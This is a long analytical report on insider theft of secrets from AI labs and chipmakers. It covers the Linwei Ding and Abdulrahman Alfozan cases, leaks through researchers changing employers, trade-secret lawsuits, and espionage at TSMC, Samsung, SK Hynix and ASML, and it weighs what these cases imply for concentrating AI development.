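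According to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*, Chhabria described Ding's theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble." Twelve days later, at the sentencing on September 1, he called it a "systematic, brazen effort to steal Google's property." The two descriptions are compatible if Ding copied files steadily for a year but had no workable plan for using them.

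The sentencing guidelines suggested zero to six months, and Ding's lawyers asked for three months of home confinement. Chhabria thought the range was too low for the offense and sentenced Ding to a year less a day in prison and two years of supervised release. Ding must also pay more than $189,000 in restitution and a $25,000 fine, according to Business Today's *Ex Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology*. He is appealing. In October the State Department sanctioned his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*, so the government still treats him as a foreign threat even though the court acquitted him of espionage.

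The acquittal removes the best-documented example of an AI insider stealing for a state. It does less to show that states are not a danger. If Zhisuan had succeeded, the Chinese government could have used its computing platform whatever Ding intended when he copied the files. A lab's security team therefore has to consider where files end up, even though courts have to consider intent.

The sentence looks like a weak deterrent. Someone who expects to become chief executive of a well-funded company may well accept the risk of a year in prison, particularly if they think they can leave the country first.

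### Abdulrahman Alfozan at OpenAI

Alfozan, 35, is a Saudi citizen who studied at MIT and Berkeley and worked at Meta for five years. He joined OpenAI in July 2025 as an engineer on the product team, not in research. CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office* puts his pay at $385,000 a year, plus a $2.2 million stock grant when he joined. He had been a US permanent resident since 2020 and had applied for citizenship.

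On September 30, 2026, OpenAI staff found a thumb-sized recorder wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room. The recorder's main component sells for $24. The company concluded that someone had put the recorder there about two days earlier, according to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). Staff found it during a routine check, according to Antena 3's *Un inginer saudit de la OpenAI a înregistrat în secret ședințele companiei*, a Romanian report citing the Financial Times.

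Executives used the room to discuss unpublished research, product plans and business deals, and met government officials there around the time the recorder was in place. Only executives and their assistants could book the room. Prosecutors say Alfozan was not authorized to take part in meetings there.

The room had no camera in September, so no footage shows anyone planting the device. Cameras elsewhere in the office filmed Alfozan near the room eight times that month, according to Kikar HaShabbat's *הסיפור שמסעיר את ארה"ב*. After the discovery, OpenAI put a camera inside, and on October 5 it filmed him coming in and looking behind the television. The same day, security staff opened a bag he had left unattended in another room and found a similar recorder, his wallet and his identity card. OpenAI said it also used its own AI models to analyze the device and identify who had planted it.

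Prosecutors also allege that between August 17 and September 16 he asked an internal productivity tool where outside partners usually met OpenAI staff and which meetings a particular room had that day. They attribute to him questions typed into his wife's chatbot account about building a hidden recorder. According to Antena 3, he repeatedly asked Codex, an OpenAI tool, about the company's meetings with Saudi Arabia's communications ministry and with Humain, an AI company backed by the Saudi sovereign wealth fund. Ministry officials had visited OpenAI on September 9.

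FBI agents arrested him on October 9, according to the Justice Department. (The National's *Saudi man suspected of spying on OpenAI released on bond* (2026) gives October 8.) OpenAI fired him the day he was arrested. He, his wife and their baby had one-way tickets to Saudi Arabia for October 12. Prosecutors charged him with one crime, using or trying to use a device to intercept spoken conversations, which carries up to five years in prison and a $250,000 fine.

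OpenAI said it had no sign that he had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data. So even if every accusation is true, the case is about conversations. These were valuable, but a stolen recording of executives discussing a partnership does not let anyone run or train a model.

### The Saudi contacts

Several officials presented the arrest as a matter of national security. FBI director Kash Patel described an attempt to capture discussions of OpenAI's "super intelligence" technology, and Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, promised to protect American intellectual property from foreign threats. *The charged OpenAI engineer had a one-way ticket out of the US* (Constantin, 2026) noted that the Justice Department's counterintelligence section was helping with the case and that nobody had accused a foreign government of directing Alfozan.

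The evidence for a Saudi connection is mostly messages and travel. According to the prosecutors' October memorandum, Alfozan exchanged WhatsApp messages with a member of the Saudi royal family throughout 2025 and 2026, most recently on October 5. The royal urged him to come home and join a Saudi AI initiative. Alfozan agreed but said he would not leave until his stock vested. Prosecutors also say that in August and September he was in touch with communications ministry officials, including the minister, Abdullah Alswaha. Alswaha visited San Francisco in September and attended a round table that Alfozan hosted.

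After Alfozan's arrest, the Saudi consulate rebooked his wife and baby on an earlier flight, but they left on October 10 on tickets that a Saudi naval officer had bought. The consulate offered to pay his whole bond, which troubled Alex Tse, the magistrate judge handling his detention. Tse kept Alfozan in custody. "It reads like it's a complete blank check," he said on October 19, according to Metz and Mekelburg in *OpenAI staffer accused of planting recording device in office denied bail*.

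Many of these facts have a possible innocent explanation. The naval officer is the brother-in-law of Alfozan's wife. Her US work authorization had ended, and Alfozan's lawyers said immigration rules required her to leave by October 12. Alfozan was about to start two months of parental leave, and he had flown to and from Saudi Arabia 20 times in five years. He was also open about his plans. The Los Angeles Times' *Here's what we know about the man who allegedly bugged an OpenAI* describes an Arabic podcast on which he said he wanted to build expertise in the United States before going home. A consulate may help a detained citizen, and a government that wants an AI industry will try to attract engineers abroad, even if neither ordered a theft.

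The recorders are harder to explain innocently. *Lawyer of arrested OpenAI engineer says allegations are 'wholly out of character'* (Forlini, 2026) quotes the engineer's first lawyer, William Pernik. His defense later described him as an overly curious tinkerer with no worse intentions. When prosecutors pointed to electronic devices in his home, his lawyers told the court that these monitored heat, water use and the family cat's litter box.

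A love of gadgets could explain building a recorder more easily than it explains the audio files prosecutors say they found on the former OpenAI engineer's computer. Their November 23 filing described hundreds of files, including dozens of recordings of meetings or conversations at OpenAI during September. He had sorted them by date, renamed them by content and used AI software to transcribe some, according to The Straits Times' *Detained ex-OpenAI engineer likely captured secrets on hidden bug, US says* (2026). Some had apparently been uploaded to Dropbox, an online storage service. His phone held a photograph of a confidential term sheet for a partnership between OpenAI and another company. Antena 3 adds that the recordings total more than 160 hours and include at least one meeting between OpenAI and a foreign government.

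### Why the charge is only interception

A grand jury indicted Alfozan on October 27 for interception alone, according to Tom's Hardware's *Saudi OpenAI eavesdropper who bugged company office had hundreds of private recordings* (2026). His case then went to Chhabria, the judge who had acquitted Ding of espionage two months earlier. At a hearing in November, Chhabria questioned whether Alfozan should stay in jail unless the government disclosed evidence that might support a more serious charge.

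In the week of November 16, prosecutors told the court they were "not aware of any" evidence that the engineer had spied, stolen trade secrets or worked for a foreign government, according to the Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ*, which cites the New York Times. On November 24, Judge Tse ordered his release, saying, "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now."

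At the same hearing, prosecutor Nick Parker said that investigators had found 540 recordings on one of Alfozan's devices, dozens of them of OpenAI meetings, and that his computer certainly held trade-secret material. Possessing a trade secret is only part of the crime, so this may be consistent with the previous week's statement. To prove trade-secret theft, prosecutors would need to show that he meant to use the material to benefit someone other than OpenAI. To prove economic espionage, they would need to show that he knew or intended that a foreign government would gain from it. To prove the separate crime of acting in the United States as an unregistered agent of a foreign government, they would need evidence that he was working under that government's direction or control. The FBI agent Wu alleged that crime in her 2019 complaint about Saudi Arabia's recruits at Twitter.

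Interception is much easier to prove. Prosecutors need to show that he secretly recorded, or tried to record, other people's private conversations, and his motive hardly matters. A conviction could therefore leave open the most important security question, which is whether he was collecting information for anyone else.

Alfozan must pay half of his $1 million bond, and three long-time friends guarantee the rest. He has to wear a GPS ankle monitor, obey a curfew and stay in the Northern District of California. His new lawyer, David Rizk, predicted that most or all of the government's concerns would "prove illusory." The trial is due to start on January 20, 2027, though the defense plans to ask for a delay. Constantin (2026) first reported the date in *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial*.

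In both cases the government initially claimed more than its evidence supported. The Justice Department's first AI espionage conviction lasted less than seven months. Intelligence officials presented the OpenAI arrest as a defense against foreign threats, but about five weeks later prosecutors said they knew of no espionage. Neither case is a proven example of a state obtaining a frontier lab's secrets through an insider. Investigators are still examining Alfozan's devices, and more serious charges could follow.

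| | Linwei Ding, Google | Abdulrahman Alfozan, OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Role | Software engineer | Engineer on the product team |
| Access | Confidential files on AI data centers, as part of his job | No right to take part in meetings in the room |
| What he took | Files on chips, networking and the software that runs them; no weights | Allegedly, recordings of dozens of meetings and a photograph of a term sheet; OpenAI reports no sign that he took weights or code |
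| Beneficiary | His own Chinese company; the judge found insufficient evidence that he meant to help the government | None charged; prosecutors point to Saudi contacts, and he denies acting for Saudi Arabia |
| Speed of detection | Copying lasted over 11 months; charges came 22 months after it began | Staff found the recorder about two days after its installation, but he had allegedly been recording throughout September; arrest nine days after the find |
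| Outcome | Guilty on seven theft counts, acquitted on seven espionage counts; a year less a day in prison; appeal pending | Not-guilty plea to one interception charge; free on bond; trial due January 20, 2027 |

### How much concentration mattered

Ding's case gives some support to the claim that large labs attract theft because they hold more. Zhisuan's selling point was its founder's experience with a ten-thousand-chip platform, which very few employers could have given him because very few had the hardware. If Google's researchers had scattered to fifty startups in 2021, none of the startups would have owned such a platform, but Google still would have, and someone in Ding's job there could have copied the same files. Computing power and researchers are usually concentrated in the same organizations, but this theft depended mainly on the computing power.

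If the accusations are right, OpenAI's size made its conference room worth bugging. Partners, executives and officials met there, and ministries don't usually send delegations to a company of thirty people. But the royal's messages, as prosecutors have described them, are about hiring Alfozan, not obtaining documents, and good engineers at a smaller lab would get offers like that too.

Alfozan's stock is relevant to the argument that wealthy employees have too much to lose by stealing. He told the royal that he would not leave until it vested. If prosecutors are right about the recordings, the $2.2 million grant gave him a reason to stay but did not keep him honest. This is only one case, and nobody can count the employees whom similar grants have deterred from stealing.

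The two companies performed very differently at detection. Google is far larger than any startup and had strong reasons to monitor its network, but Ding copied files for almost a year, and his badge records showed him at work while he was in China. False badge scans work better in a company where managers rely on badge records to know who is in. In an office of ten, somebody would probably have noticed his absence.

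OpenAI had people who inspected its rooms, cameras in its corridors, and staff who could install another camera and wait for the culprit to return. Few startups would have all of these. OpenAI's size helped in this case, but only after Alfozan had already recorded dozens of meetings, according to prosecutors. Luck and carelessness also helped. Whoever planted the recorder left it in place until the next inspection, and Alfozan left a bag containing another recorder and his identity card where security staff could open it.

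His questions to OpenAI's internal tools illustrate a risk to compartmentalization. The company restricted who could book the executive room, but an engineer outside those meetings could still try to get the room's schedule from a software assistant. An assistant with access to everyone's calendars and messages can bypass the separation between teams unless it limits each user to what they are allowed to see. It also keeps a log, which prosecutors are now using against him. At a startup, he might not have needed the assistant or the recorder, because he would have been in the meetings.

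Court records aren't enough to tell whether large labs suffer more insider theft than small ones, because large labs may also catch a bigger share of their thieves. Suppose ten insiders steal from large labs and ten from small ones, and large labs catch five of theirs while small labs catch one. The police could then receive five times as many cases from large labs, even though the number of thefts was the same. Ding and Alfozan both worked for very large companies, which is what one would expect whether such companies attract more thieves or merely catch more of them.

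Neither case involved model weights, but this evidence has the same weakness. Labs may guard weight files better than documents and conversations, as expected, or someone may have copied a set of weights without being noticed.

Criminal cases also give a distorted picture of why and how employees take secrets. Prosecutors need evidence to show a jury, so they bring cases against people who leave behind upload logs or hidden recorders. An employee who memorizes a training method and explains it to a new employer leaves much less evidence, and changing jobs is legal.

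## Secrets that leave when researchers change employers

Researchers who move from one lab to another can legally take most of what they know, including their skill at training models, their judgment about which experiments are worth running and their memories of what failed. They may also remember algorithmic secrets, though, and neither they nor their new employers can always tell these from ordinary expertise.

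An engineer who copies source code before resigning breaks the law. One who signs a confidentiality agreement and then explains the old lab's unpublished method to a new team usually does too. The law is much less clear when a researcher who knows that an expensive approach failed at the old lab never suggests it at the new one. The new lab saves months of computing, even though the researcher copied no files and disclosed nothing confidential.

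Access controls limit who can open or copy a file, but they don't stop someone who read it for work from resigning and using what they remember elsewhere. The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted thought that even RAND's weakest class of attacker, an amateur with $1,000, could exploit former employees. Many people who leave may not realize that what they know is proprietary.

### What counts as a secret, and what it is worth

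RAND uses "algorithmic insight" to mean a technique, method or piece of design know-how that materially improves an AI system's efficiency, performance or ease of deployment. The term covers discoveries about training, such as a new architecture or a better way to clean data. It also covers methods that improve a model after its main training, and ways to run a finished model more cheaply or get better answers from it. It excludes model weights, raw datasets and anything already public.

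How hard an insight is to protect depends on how complex it is, how many people need it, where it is recorded, and whether outsiders can infer it from the product. Complexity matters most when someone resigns, because nobody can memorize a training system of tens of thousands of lines of code, but a new prompt format may take only a few sentences to explain. RAND found no strong link between how important an insight is and how easy it is to protect.

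At the pace of improvement RAND reports, a lab gets roughly three times as much from the same chips each year, so a lab whose methods are a year out of date needs about three times as many chips to keep up. If it spends $1 billion on training, hiring people who know the current methods could be worth as much as another $2 billion in chips. Any single secret is probably worth less, because the tripling reflects all improvements together, including many that labs published.

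RAND's example is DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose models rivaled leading American ones on several benchmarks with about a tenth of the computing and budget. But the $5.6 million DeepSeek reported covered only the final training run, and analysts put its total hardware spending at well over $500 million. RAND credits the result partly to DeepSeek's own innovations, so the example is evidence that good methods can make up for a shortage of chips, not that DeepSeek stole its methods.

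For protection, RAND adapts its five security levels to insights. The levels are cumulative, and each also assumes the matching protections for weights.

| Level | Main measures that bear on what people know |
|---|---|
| 1 | Almost none; mostly ordinary computer security |
| 2 | Sharing sensitive research only with teams that need it; security training; formal exit procedures |
| 3 | Named compartments with access lists and separate confidentiality agreements; monitoring for unusual behavior; no personal devices for AI research |
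| 4 | Two-person access to the most sensitive insights; strict travel rules; reporting of relationships; compulsory vacations, which can expose irregularities while someone is away |
| 5 | Security clearances or an equivalent check; nobody working in more than one top compartment; no remote work; housing on site |

None of these measures controls where people work after they resign. For those who leave, RAND suggests confidentiality agreements, exit screening and a clear explanation of the consequences of sharing secrets. Compartmentalizing information probably does more, because it limits what people know when they resign.

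### What the law allows

California, where many of the leading labs are based, voids agreements that bar employees from joining a competitor, so a lab there can't stop a researcher from resigning and immediately starting at a rival. The state strengthened the ban in January 2024, according to Mondaq's *File First, Pay Later*, a legal analysis of the recent lawsuits. Employees can now sue over such clauses, the ban covers agreements signed in other states, and employers must tell staff that the clauses are void.

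Elsewhere, employers can often delay a researcher's move to a competitor. English courts, for example, will enforce reasonable "garden leave" clauses, under which a departing employee stays on the payroll through a notice period but does no work and can't start at a competitor. Researchers at the same company can therefore face quite different restrictions in London and California.

California employers can still rely on trade-secret law, but it does not bar people from using what they remember. In *Hooked Media Group v. Apple* (2020), a California appeals court ruled for Apple, which had hired a competitor's employees. The court held that letting a company sue a former employee for using his own knowledge in a new job would amount to imposing a non-compete agreement after the fact. An employer needs evidence of a separate wrongful act.

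Mondaq cites 1,552 new federal trade-secret cases in 2025, about 20% more than in 2024 and the most since the current federal law took effect in 2016. Lawyers quoted in Law360's *In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard* attribute the AI cases to fierce competition for engineers and the weakness of other legal protection for AI technology. The filing counts provide little evidence for the common assumption that California's ban on noncompete agreements also pushes employers into court. The busiest federal district in 2025, which includes Los Angeles, had 100 cases, or 6% of the total, which is about the same as its share of the US population.

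### xAI against Li and OpenAI

Elon Musk's company xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, sued its former engineer Xuechen Li on August 28, 2025. In its *Complaint* (2025), xAI accused him of breaking his confidentiality agreement, stealing trade secrets, violating California's computer-access law and committing fraud. According to heise online's *No plausible claim*, xAI said Li had admitted taking its entire source code. The company also wanted the court to keep him from working at OpenAI. The later rulings in OpenAI's favor did not decide the claims against Li, because they came in a separate case in which OpenAI was the only defendant.

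xAI sued OpenAI itself that September, accusing it of poaching employees to get at confidential information. OpenAI replied, in its *Motion to Dismiss, or in the Alternative, to Strike*, that xAI had not alleged that OpenAI acquired, used or even knew about the secrets. On February 24, 2026, Judge Rita Lin agreed and dismissed the suit, though she let xAI try again. The complaint named eight employees who had left for OpenAI at around the same time. xAI accused two of them of taking source code while they were talking to an OpenAI recruiter, but as Engadget's *xAI's trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI has been dismissed* reported, it did not claim that the recruiter had told them to. Lin thought xAI might have a case against a couple of its former employees.

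xAI then asked for six months to look for evidence, and Lin refused because a company must investigate before it sues. Its final version came down to one event. Li had allegedly described the reinforcement learning and other post-training methods behind Grok 4 in a presentation to OpenAI during recruitment. xAI said he had shown or read aloud a slide marked "confidential." Lin found that OpenAI's engineers could have taken the word innocently, for instance as a reference to the secrecy of the hiring process. She also held that a company does not "acquire" a trade secret, in the sense the law requires, by passively hearing what a candidate volunteers.

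The judge dismissed xAI's trade secret case against OpenAI for good on June 15, 2026, calling further amendment "futile," according to Claims Journal's *Judge Dismisses Musk's xAI Trade Secret Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (2026). In July, OpenAI asked the court to make xAI pay just over $1 million of its legal fees.

The ruling did not settle whether Li revealed anything. If he did, OpenAI learned some of xAI's most valuable methods from a talk, and xAI has no claim against OpenAI unless it can show that OpenAI sought them out. Even with a stronger complaint, xAI would have had to prove that OpenAI used the methods. *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*, by Beck Reed Riden, a law firm that handles such cases, explains that this is difficult because an outsider can rarely tell from a finished model how its maker trained it.

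### Apple against OpenAI

Apple sued OpenAI, its hardware subsidiary io Products and two former Apple employees on July 10, 2026. The secrets at issue concern consumer devices, not AI methods, but Apple's complaint contains the most detailed allegations of how confidential information moves through hiring.

Apple says that an engineer, Chang Liu, kept a company laptop, used a login flaw to reach Apple's shared folders after he left, and downloaded dozens of confidential files while working for OpenAI. It says that Tang Tan, OpenAI's hardware chief and a former Apple employee, asked job candidates about unreleased Apple products by their internal codenames and told them to bring actual parts to interviews. Tan and colleagues also allegedly gave recruits an internal Apple document about its security checks on departing staff, so the recruits would have known what Apple would look for before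 they gave notice.

Apple later said that at least 11 more former employees had kept or used its information (Law360, *Apple Says Even More OpenAI Workers Stole Trade Secrets*). On October 14, Judge Edward Davila said he was "highly likely" to side with Apple on an injunction. OpenAI, which denies the allegations, then agreed not to use the disputed secrets while the case continues and to make forensic copies of 14 employees' devices (The Straits Times, *OpenAI vows not to use trade secrets allegedly taken from Apple*). The trial is set for July 19, 2027 (Sellers, 2026, *A trial date is set in Apple and OpenAI’s ongoing legal battle*).

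In counterclaims on November 27, OpenAI said that it had also lost secrets, through an engineer who joined it in December 2025, left six months later and went back to Apple. OpenAI says he sent confidential documents to his personal accounts, including 76 pages on measuring and controlling an unreleased component, and then briefed Apple managers in July. Apple denies using him to obtain secrets. Libnanews' *Industrial secrets* notes that no court has found that either company stole from the other.

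Apple's lawsuit has got much further than xAI's did because Apple can point to downloads, messages, parts and a circulated document. Someone who carries away an algorithmic secret in memory leaves no such evidence. The lawsuits therefore probably discourage copying more than talking, and pose little risk to a careful researcher who takes no files.

### How long a method stays secret

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say that rivals may take from weeks to years to match or overtake an insight, and give no average. The time depends largely on what outsiders can learn from the product. They could see that a reasoning model works through a problem before it answers and start imitating it, but a subtle training trick may leave no visible sign.

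Departures give another rough estimate. Suppose 50 people know a method, a tenth of them leave each year, and 60% of those who leave join Anthropic, Meta or OpenAI, the same share as in Zeki's count of people leaving DeepMind. Three people a year would then join one of those rivals, and the first would arrive after about four months on average. The first would arrive after about 12 days if 500 people knew the method, and after about ten months if 20 did.

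The 10% departure rate is invented, and labs may pay more to keep the people who know the most valuable methods. Some of those who leave will also keep their promises of confidentiality. The estimate is best read as the time before a rival employs someone who could explain the method, not the time before the rival uses it.

Paid notice helps most with methods that lose their value quickly. At the rate of progress RAND estimates, the computing needed for a given result falls by about 40% over a six-month notice period, so a researcher's knowledge of the old lab's methods is worth much less by the end. But a method that would have stayed secret for five years is still valuable when the notice period ends.

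### Fewer destinations, larger departures

If an industry has five labs, a researcher who leaves one can take a secret to any of the other four. If it has only two, at most two labs can end up with the secret. The number of labs holding the secret matters because an outside thief needs only one copy. When a researcher takes a method from OpenAI to Anthropic, OpenAI suffers a commercial loss and a foreign state gains nothing directly, but that state now has another lab from which it could steal the method.

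At the observed rates, departing researchers would carry secrets into those buildings fairly quickly. After two years in the 50-person example, ten people have left, and there is about a 65% chance that each of the three rivals has hired at least one of them. Labs that exchange staff this often will tend to hold many of the same secrets. This strengthens the case for concentration, because merging labs reduces the expected loss from theft most when their secrets overlap.

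However, a researcher who leaves a very large lab may take more secrets than one who leaves a smaller lab, just as a thief on a large lab's staff can steal more, unless the lab limits what each person knows.

Spinout labs are the bigger problem for concentration because they remove the limit on the number of copies of a secret. In the earlier example of two large labs, one poorly guarded spinout raised the yearly chance of a theft from about 6% to 20%. Three such spinouts would raise it to 42%, though not every founder takes a secret worth stealing. But having few large employers may itself encourage spinouts, since a researcher who dislikes all of them has few other ways to keep doing the work.

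Researchers may also leave in groups to start companies, as Jeff Dean and his colleagues did. If they come from different compartments, they can piece together a method that none of them knew in full. In California, their old employer can't use a non-compete agreement to stop them from starting the company.

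## Espionage cases in the semiconductor industry

Among industries with a long court record of espionage, advanced chipmaking is the closest comparison to frontier AI. A few firms hold most of the expertise, and governments that lack it want it. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes the most advanced processors. Samsung, SK Hynix and the American company Micron dominate the memory chips that AI systems need. ASML, in the Netherlands, is the only supplier of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest circuits using light of very short wavelength. TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix and ASML have all lost secrets through people who worked for them.

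### TSMC and its supplier

The theft from TSMC began with a supplier, not a foreign state. Chen Li-ming left an engineering job at TSMC for the marketing division of the Taiwanese subsidiary of Tokyo Electron, a Japanese company that sells chipmaking machines. Tokyo Electron wanted TSMC to use its etching equipment, which carves patterns into chips, for the new 2-nanometer process (smaller numbers mark newer generations).

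From August 2023, Chen Li-ming got two old friends who were engineers at TSMC, Wu Ping-chun and Ko Yi-ping, to open internal files on their work laptops while he photographed the screens, according to the Hong Kong news agency 香港中通社's report *台積電洩密案 兩前工程師各判10年、6年徒刑* (2026). Another TSMC engineer, Chen Wei-chieh, had no access to the database he wanted, so he borrowed the login of a colleague who didn't know what it was for. He sent Chen Li-ming photographs until June 2025.

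TSMC noticed irregularities, investigated, and reported the case on July 8, 2025, nearly two years after the first photographs. In April 2026 a court sentenced Chen Li-ming to ten years in prison, Chen Wei-chieh to six, Wu to three and Ko to two. It also fined the Tokyo Electron subsidiary NT$150 million (about $4.8 million), but the company can avoid the fine by paying TSMC and the treasury a combined NT$150 million (Taipei Times, *Offenders sentenced up to 10 years for spying on TSMC*, 2026). The Supreme Court rejected both Chens' appeals on July 30 (謝, *台積電洩密案 2前工程師各判10年、6年定讞*, 2026).

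Tokyo Electron wanted an order from TSMC. It does not make processors, so it had no need to catch up with TSMC's technology. After the first indictments, it said it had found no evidence that the 2-nanometer technology had reached anyone else, though investigators later found TSMC secrets still in its storage. TSMC's dominance creates a risk that counting labs misses. A supplier has more reason to steal from a customer whose orders every supplier needs, and merging customers doesn't reduce the number of suppliers.

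Taiwan's law is also tougher than the American one. Its National Security Act protects "national core key technologies," which include manufacturing processes more advanced than 14 nanometers, according to ABC Color's *Taiwán impone penas de hasta 10 años de cárcel* (2026). The main offense is taking such a secret intending it to be used abroad, even by a private company from a friendly country. Under such a rule, prosecutors in Linwei Ding's case would probably have needed to show only that he meant to use Google's files in China, not that he meant to help the Chinese government.

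### Samsung's memory recipe

CXMT, now China's largest maker of DRAM (a computer's working memory), hired people from Samsung in 2016. That September, a Samsung engineer surnamed Park allegedly copied the steps of Samsung's 18-nanometer DRAM process by hand onto 12 pages and carried them out of the building. Park is now the subject of an Interpol notice, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Ex-Samsung employee's chip leak sentence cut on appeal*.

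CXMT offered money and, according to staff testimony, also made threats. Jeon, who spent 28 years at Samsung before overseeing equipment purchases at CXMT, received about 2.9 billion won ($2 million) over six years, including stock options. He testified that in late 2016 CXMT's chief executive, David Wang, summoned the Korean staff and demanded every Samsung recipe and equipment detail they had. Wang allegedly said that anyone who held back would be reported to the Korean government. Jeon had a reason to stress the pressure, since the appeal court counted his testimony in his favor when it cut his sentence from seven years to five. 채 (2026) reported in *100% 삼성 것"... 중국 유명 반도체회사, 이런 식으로 제품 만들고 있다* that he also admitted on appeal that the process CXMT used was Samsung's.

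Jeon was one of many people involved. Kim, who led the first phase of CXMT's development work, was sentenced to six years and four months in prison in April 2026 after a retrial. A former Samsung executive who led the second phase is on trial, as are former team leaders for eight key manufacturing steps. CXMT therefore had both the document and a good part of the team that knew how to use it.

Even with the stolen plan, CXMT did not reach 18 nanometers until 2023, seven years after Park's notes. It had begun mass production on a 22-nanometer process in 2019. Experienced manufacturers usually need three to five years to develop a new DRAM process, and a newcomer needs longer. The plan lists about 600 steps, with settings for temperature, pressure and equipment, but as the Russian technology site iXBT pointed out, it leaves out the design of the memory cells and the masks that carry the circuit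 pattern. The plan must have saved CXMT many failed experiments, but nobody has shown publicly how many years it saved or which products benefited.

*"SamsungGate" skandalında casus çalışana 7 yıl hapis*, an article in the Turkish newspaper Yeniçağ, gives an estimate that Samsung spent 1.6 trillion won over five years on this generation of memory. CXMT paid Jeon less than 0.2% of that, though it also paid other recruits and had to build the factories.

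CXMT has closed part of the gap. South Korean authorities said the leak helped open the way to Chinese high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory chips used in AI systems, according to Reuters' *Former Samsung researcher jailed for leaking chip technology to Chinese firm* (2026). Prosecutors have an incentive to describe the damage as large, however. In April 2026, CXMT was still trying to break into the AI memory market, which Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron dominated, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Samsung engineer handed 6-year jail sentence in South Korea over China leak*.

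The SK Hynix case is much smaller and concerns image sensors, the chips in phone cameras, rather than memory. A former employee in the company's China office printed or photographed documents about the sensors and put some of the contents in a résumé that he sent to a Chinese firm in 2022. SK Hynix recovered most of the material, and the Seoul High Court upheld an 18-month sentence in August 2026, according to Reuters' *Former SK Hynix employee jailed for leaking information to a Chinese firm*. *Ex-SK Hynix employee gets 18 months for leaking chip secrets to Chinese firms* (Wang, 2026) names HiSilicon, Huawei's chip unit, among the companies he had approached for work. Nobody seems to have recruited him. He offered the secrets himself to get a job, which costs the company receiving them less than a spying operation would.

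### ASML, Russia and the Shenzhen prototype

German Aksenov, a Russian engineer, worked in the Dutch chip industry from 2015 to 2024, including at ASML and the chipmaker NXP. Between January 2023 and August 2024, he sent a contact in Russia files about setting up a chip production line. WorldECR's *Netherlands sentences engineer in landmark sanctions case* (2025) reported that the authorities learned of it only because the companies found unauthorized access to their systems and reported it. Bulin's *A man who shared technological information with Russians was convicted* reported that his unauthorized access to an employer's network had lasted more than four years.

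In July 2025 a Rotterdam court sentenced him to three years in prison for computer intrusion and for giving Russia technical help in breach of EU sanctions. Prosecutors had asked for four years. The court acquitted him of taking payment. The Dutch trade magazine Computable reported from an earlier hearing that, according to the Dutch intelligence service, he had been in contact with an officer of the SVR, Russia's foreign intelligence service. "I didn't ask myself if these files were allowed to be sent to Russia," he told the court. The conviction was for sending the instructions, so it doesn't establish whether Russia ever built the line.

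China's approach to ASML is harder to classify as espionage, because much of it is hiring. Reuters' *Beijing's secret project recruits ex-Western engineers to reverse-engineer EUV chips* (December 2025) cited unnamed sources in describing a prototype EUV machine that a team of former ASML engineers had built in a guarded laboratory in Shenzhen. TechSpot's *China may have reverse-engineered an EUV machine* reported that China had offered semiconductor specialists housing subsidies and signing bonuses of 3 to 5 million yuan (up to $700,000). According to the Reuters text quoted on SemiWiki, one recruit received an identity card in a false name with his bonus, and then recognized former colleagues who were also working under aliases.

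Winning in court gave ASML little protection against trade-secret theft. In 2019 it obtained an $845 million judgment against a former engineer, but he declared bankruptcy and, TechSpot reports, later resumed operations in Beijing with state support.

By October 2026 the prototype could generate EUV light but had not produced a working chip. ANI's *Experts see political signaling behind China's EUV claims* reports that Beijing's target is 2028, though people close to the project thought 2030 more realistic. Ahn Jin-ho, a specialist at Hanyang University in Seoul, doubts even the later date. In The Korea Herald's *Why China’s EUV ambitions are unlikely this decade*, he pointed out that Nikon and Canon, which once dominated lithography, never mastered EUV. The machines have more than 100,000 components, and ASML depends on optics from Carl Zeiss that nobody else can easily make.

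Some Chinese progress doesn't depend on ASML's former staff. Langdao Silex, founded by people from a Tsinghua University plasma laboratory, has shown an EUV light source that produces about 15 watts, while commercial machines need roughly 500. Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source* compared this with the sources in ASML's early machines, which produced around 10 watts in 2007 and 11 in 2012. The companies measured power at different points, and the comparison probably favors Langdao Silex.

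### Recipes, methods and weights

Each of these thefts gave the thief instructions that were hard to carry out. A chip recipe is useless without the machines it was written for, and even engineers who have those machines spend years finding out why most of their chips don't work. Much of what they learn is never written down, which is why CXMT and the Shenzhen laboratory wanted people as well as files.

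Stolen designs can quickly lead to production when the thief has everything else needed to use them. In a case outside the chip industry, a former Philips engineer copied blueprints for the X-ray tubes in CT scanners, passed them to Guoli, a Chinese competitor, and persuaded colleagues to join it. Guoli set up a production line near the experienced workers at a Philips factory that was closing, and its tubes are still on sale in China, according to IO+'s *Industrial espionage* (2026).

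A thief needs almost none of this unwritten know-how to use stolen model weights, because the file already contains the results of what the lab's engineers learned but never wrote down. Nothing in the chip cases is comparable. The closest equivalent might be stealing a finished factory, and even then the thief would have to keep it running. The chip cases therefore make the harm from a weight theft look slower and easier to contain than it would be.

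Algorithmic secrets fall somewhere between the two. A training method also requires equipment and skilled people, but the equipment is general-purpose. A lab that already trains large models has the chips, data and staff, and may lack only the idea, whereas CXMT had to build a factory around Samsung's process.

Stolen AI methods also lose value faster than stolen chip recipes. CXMT could wait seven years to use an 18-nanometer recipe because the memory it produced still sold in 2023. If the computing needed for a given AI result keeps halving every eight months, as the RAND researchers estimated, it would fall more than a thousandfold in seven years, and a method stolen at the start would be nearly worthless. An AI thief therefore has to use a method quickly, which a well-equipped one can do.

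### Whether the leaders fared better

Most of the firms targeted in these cases were industry leaders, which fits the claim that concentration attracts thieves. Anyone who wanted EUV technology had to go to ASML, because no other company had it. In memory, three companies held broadly similar knowledge, so CXMT could in principle have targeted the least careful of them. It took Samsung's process, and its Korean staff had come from Samsung. This evidence is thin, but it suggests that a thief who works through recruits may choose the firm whose people he can hire over the firm with the weakest security.

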